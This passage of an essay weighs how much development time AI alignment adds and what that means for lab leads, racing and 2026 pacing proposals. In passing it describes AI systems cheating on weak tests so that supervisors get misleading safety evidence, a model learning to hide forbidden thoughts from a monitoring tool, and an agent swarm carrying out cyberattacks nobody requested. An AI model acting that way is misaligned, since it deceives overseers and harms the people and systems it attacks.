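AI can therefore make Yudkowsky's proposition true without lengthening the alignment work, but it can also make the proposition false. If alignment would add two years to a ten-year project, the proposition holds. If AI then doubles the speed of all the work, alignment adds only one year, and the proposition still requires two.

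METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR thought that research done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

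Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers whether extra research labour is useful without extra computing power. Researchers need computers to run experiments, so a lab's many AI workers might all end up waiting for results. Davidson argued that a doubling of speed without such a bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of the view that limited computing power holds back research. He still thought it plausible that it would do so later.

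No comparable estimate exists for alignment research, and there are reasons to expect a smaller speed-up. Capabilities researchers can often tell from a benchmark score whether an idea has worked, and an AI can use the same score to improve its own attempts. Alignment researchers have fewer such measures, and some of their work requires judging which directions are safer. The cheating that AISI found would be especially harmful here, because an AI that exploits a weak test could give its supervisors misleading evidence that a system is safe.

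Some alignment problems may also gain little from more workers, whether human or AI. A thousand AIs can test a thousand models at once, but finding the right way to think about a problem may take a series of ideas that each depend on the one before. Copies of the same AI might also share blind spots. How much of alignment is like this is perhaps the biggest unknown in the dispute, because nobody knows which ideas are still missing.

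A careful project might also have to forgo some help from AI. Yudkowsky expected its programmers to do by hand the work that a corner-cutting project would leave to a self-improving AI. Suppose AI doubles the speed of the corner-cutting project, while the careful one, which checks what its AI does, becomes only a third faster. The careful project then takes 50% longer, even without counting time spent on alignment research. If the checks are quick and the AI is trustworthy, the delay could be slight.

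A lab that can use METR's method to estimate how much AI has sped up its capabilities research could try the same for alignment, using problems whose difficulty it had judged in advance. Forecasts made without such measurements haven't been reliable. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team didn't expect a large speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

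### Extra work and extra time

Most of Yudkowsky's engineering analogies show that strict requirements add work, but how much serial time that work adds depends on whether the rest of the project has to wait for it.

The same amount of alignment work can add different amounts of time. Suppose that a corner-cutting project takes four years and that alignment adds 40 person-years of work. If the careful team hires 40 more people who can do all of it alongside the others, the project still takes four years. If they can't start until the system is finished, they add a year. To reach the two-year delay that Yudkowsky's proposition requires, the team would also have to spend a year on things that more staff can't shorten, such as running long tests or finding the cause of a strange result.

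Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists some safeguards that delay work and some that don't. In asynchronous monitoring, the company checks its models' actions after they happen, so the models can keep working. Other safeguards can block an action, including reviews of proposed code changes, and the company also reviews a new model before staff start using it. Work that depends on a blocked change or an unapproved model has to wait. Each wait could be short, but a project may involve thousands of them.

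Some extra checking also saves time later, because a team that finds a fault early may avoid rebuilding everything that depends on it. A project that cuts corners could lose part of its advantage this way, but only through faults it cares about fixing. It can ignore a problem that makes its system unsafe as long as the system still works.

More analogies can settle the question only if they include dates. The most useful one would compare two teams that built nearly the same product, one to a strict safety standard and one to a loose one, and record when each started and finished. AI labs could provide more direct evidence by publishing how long all work on each model had to stop for a safety test or an approval.

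## What the added time means for lead time and coordination between labs

A careful project can finish before a corner-cutting rival only if its lead is longer than the time alignment adds. Suppose the rival will reach its goal in one year. Under Yudkowsky's proposition, a careful team that started from the same point would take at least 18 months, so it needs a head start of at least six months.

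Six months may be too low, because this calculation treats the rival's final year as the whole project. If the rival has one year left of a four-year project, alignment adds two years to the careful team's project, and most of that added time may still be ahead. If the careful team has left all the alignment work until last, it needs a two-year lead. To finish by the time the rival does, it would need to have already built its system and be halfway through making it safe.

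Even if a careful team finishes first, a rival that cuts corners will still build a dangerous AI. The careful team has to use what remains of its lead to persuade the rival to stop or to prevent the harm with its own AI.

### How a team could lose its lead

In July 2017, five months after Yudkowsky's page appeared, his colleague Nate Soares listed discoveries that might delay a leading team by many months. Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released the list in 2022 as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*.

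The team is an imaginary group, DeepAI, which has pushed to build AGI as fast as it reasonably can, mostly by extending the methods of the time. Its programmers more or less know how to make a system that learns and reasons across many domains. If they ignored the consequences, they could have it improving itself within a year. For now the system isn't dangerous. Soares asks what they might find out about it that would force them to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of it, and gives 17 kinds of answer. Four of them are:

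- The programmers want an alarm to go off when the system thinks about something forbidden. But its thoughts arise from interactions between many scattered parts, and no program can classify them until the team has redesigned the system to bring them together.
- The system became capable by pursuing rewards across huge amounts of data. The team now wants it to design a nanofabricator, a machine that builds things at the scale of molecules, and has no mass of examples to train it on. Nor can the programmers find the concept inside the system and make it the goal.
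- Each repair to one part of the system breaks another. The team decides that it can't safely go on until it has separated the parts, either by hand or by retraining the whole system. Soares expects either to take many months.
- The team's plan involves releasing the system among people who will try to trick or blackmail it, and it turns out to be easy to trick. Hardening it also takes many months.

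If two of these redesigns took six months each and the team had to do them one after the other, the work would take a year. By the end of that year, a reckless rival that had started out as far along as DeepAI would have a self-improving AI.

When Soares published the list, he warned that he now found it narrow. It held the first things that had come to one person's mind on a particular day, and he worried that readers would take them for a representative sample. He expected the real difficulty to be "earlier and more embarrassing". The developers would have a system made of an enormous mass of numbers and a crude tool for glimpsing its thoughts. They would find with the tool that the system was trying to kill everyone, and they would have no idea how to fix it. If they trained the system until the tool stopped finding such thoughts, it would learn to have them where the tool couldn't detect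 them. A team in that position might not be able to use even a very long lead.

Soares's list helps show how alignment could add serial time, but he gives no probabilities, and his "many months" are guesses. Some of the items are also dated. One describes a system that developers couldn't direct to work on a nanofabricator, whereas a user can now describe a new task to a language model in a sentence and the model will often attempt it, though it may not care about the task in the way its developers intend. The items about opaque systems and manipulation have held up better, since people still jailbreak models.

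A commenter on Soares's published list argues that, by default, less cautious groups will race ahead and destroy the world. To avoid this, the commenter writes, humanity needs an AGI group that is highly safety-conscious, has enough resources to hope for a lead of more than a year, and is secretive enough not to lose that lead immediately. The group has probably also had to spend years steering towards kinds of AI that are easier to align. The commenter describes what "Nate and Eliezer" expect, but doesn't attribute these conditions to either of them. A lead of more than a year would cover the six months in the first example, but not necessarily the two years in the second.

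### Racing, and slowing down together

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show why a team with a short lead has a reason to skimp on safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 1 if each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if nobody minds who wins. With enmity at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more cautious, the second team could overtake it by dropping most of its own precautions. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 40%. To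 have Yudkowsky's 25% chance of success with enmity at 1, the leading team would need a lead of 0.25, or a quarter of what a team gains by going from full safety to none. More teams make disaster more likely, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability.

All this depends on safety costing speed. If the alignment tax were negative, a team in a hurry would do the alignment work anyway.

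If alignment adds development time, a careful project needs less of a lead when its rivals slow down too. Suppose alignment adds two years. The careful project would need a six-month lead if its rival agreed to take an extra 18 months, and no lead if the rival agreed to the full two years.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

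In their model, two firms develop a technology, and every advance by the leader risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If they detect this too slowly, both may keep racing until the disaster happens. If detection is slow and each firm also strongly suspects that the other would never stop, they always race to disaster.

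The firms in the later model only need to see whether a rival has stopped, which an inspector could in principle confirm without passing on how the rival's system works. The model therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. Limited inspection also matters because a project that relies on its lead has to hide its work, which would otherwise conflict with the checks an agreement requires.

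Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out alignment research. Its firms can't restart once they stop, and the risk ends when they stop. The model helps explain how rivals could stop together, but not how long they would need to wait before resuming.

MIRI has since put its effort into an agreement of this kind. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) called on governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They expected governments would eventually need to use it, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. Decades would be far longer than Yudkowsky's two years, but having good reason to expect safety is also a much higher standard than a 25% chance.

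Lead time has a different use in this plan. If the United States were far enough ahead, it could pause alone for a while and use its lead to negotiate with other countries, and what it gave up by pausing would show them that it was serious. With a small lead or none, it would need China to pause at the same time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an agreement in which the United States and China would lead other countries in limiting the size of AI training runs, banning dangerous research and checking that members complied. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

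### How long the leads are

The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those figures appear to run only to the end of 2025. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more", and that summer the German broadcaster DW put the lag at "just a few months".

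Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further, describing the performance gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). The index also reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's ranking unless the two measure performance differently. But the 2.7% is a difference in test scores, and a rival could take a week or half a year to make it up.

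There seems to be no comparable estimate for the gaps between leading companies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer indirect evidence. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If that gap stayed the same, open-weight models would catch up with a leading company that made no progress for four months. However, comparing public models may understate a company's lead if it keeps its strongest system to itself.

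Even a lag given in months can mislead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published gaps usually measure the first, because the second has to be forecast, but a careful project needs that forecast. A rival that copies published ideas might close a seven-month gap in three months, while one short of chips might need a year.

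Taken at face value, a seven-month American lead over China is just enough to cover the six months needed for alignment if China is one year from the goal. If alignment adds two years, China would also have to delay by 17 months. No single American company can count on the seven months, because its closest rival may be another American company. Anthropic's main competitor is OpenAI, so Anthropic could use the national lead only if OpenAI slowed down too.

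### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held this decision against the company in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. A lab that stops alone loses a day of its lead for every day it waits, so a lab that is only a few months ahead can't take many precautions of this kind without losing its lead.

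By September, though, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

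He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that today's models were an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities, and developers spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

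Amodei heads a leading lab, yet his figure of a year or two is close to Yudkowsky's two years. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and the two men expect very different things from the time. Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need about that much just to have a better than 25% chance of success, while Amodei expects it to remove much of the danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers push other companies to adopt them. He denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If the strategy works, rivals take on some of the added time themselves, and a careful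 project needs less of a lead.

Amodei admits that the approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and calls even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The group doesn't expect AI's help with alignment research to cut this to a year or two. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if that failed and China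 seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is compatible with the reply if the precautions take a few months. A lead of a few months would run out long before a slowdown of many years ended.

### What the proposed delays would achieve

Amodei's proposed legislation includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a shorter version itself, keeping each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has also put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

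Lifland estimated how much the waiting periods would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to make the same estimate for superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
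|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because each new model brings another wait. It falls well short of Amodei's year or two, since researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Delaying a training run has even less effect if other research continues. Lifland put Anthropic's delay at six weeks and estimated that it would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

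These are medians from wide ranges. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. The superintelligence figures come from the same model of AI progress, so they are not independent support.

These estimates forecast how much later certain capabilities would arrive, which indicates how much time a rule might give alignment researchers. They don't measure how much extra time a careful project needs for alignment, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's claim, and they would be the same whether it needed a week or a decade. If it needs six months, even the longer waiting period would probably not provide that before AI research was fully automated.

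Even a two-week wait could help alignment researchers keep up with capabilities researchers. Anthropic's promise covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so its alignment researchers could use a new model immediately. For two weeks, they would have a better assistant than its capabilities researchers had. But if Anthropic were the only company to wait, it would mostly slow itself down, and its rivals could catch up.

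The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14 days close to insulting. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50.

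Another objection is that companies shouldn't choose the speed at all. A company that slows down bears the commercial cost while everyone shares the benefit, so it has a reason to settle for the shortest delay it can defend. Lifland supports giving government the power to block the training and release of models. He expects "many huge problems" with this because the science of assessing risk is so immature, but he prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own.

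Amodei largely accepts the point. He wants an agency that could lengthen the waiting period substantially, and says that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He and the AI Futures Project disagree more about what the government should limit. Amodei wants it to block models whose capabilities have outrun their safety and security, while the project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. With a cap, officials wouldn't have to decide whether each model was safe, but they would need some idea of how much time alignment takes to decide how low to set it.
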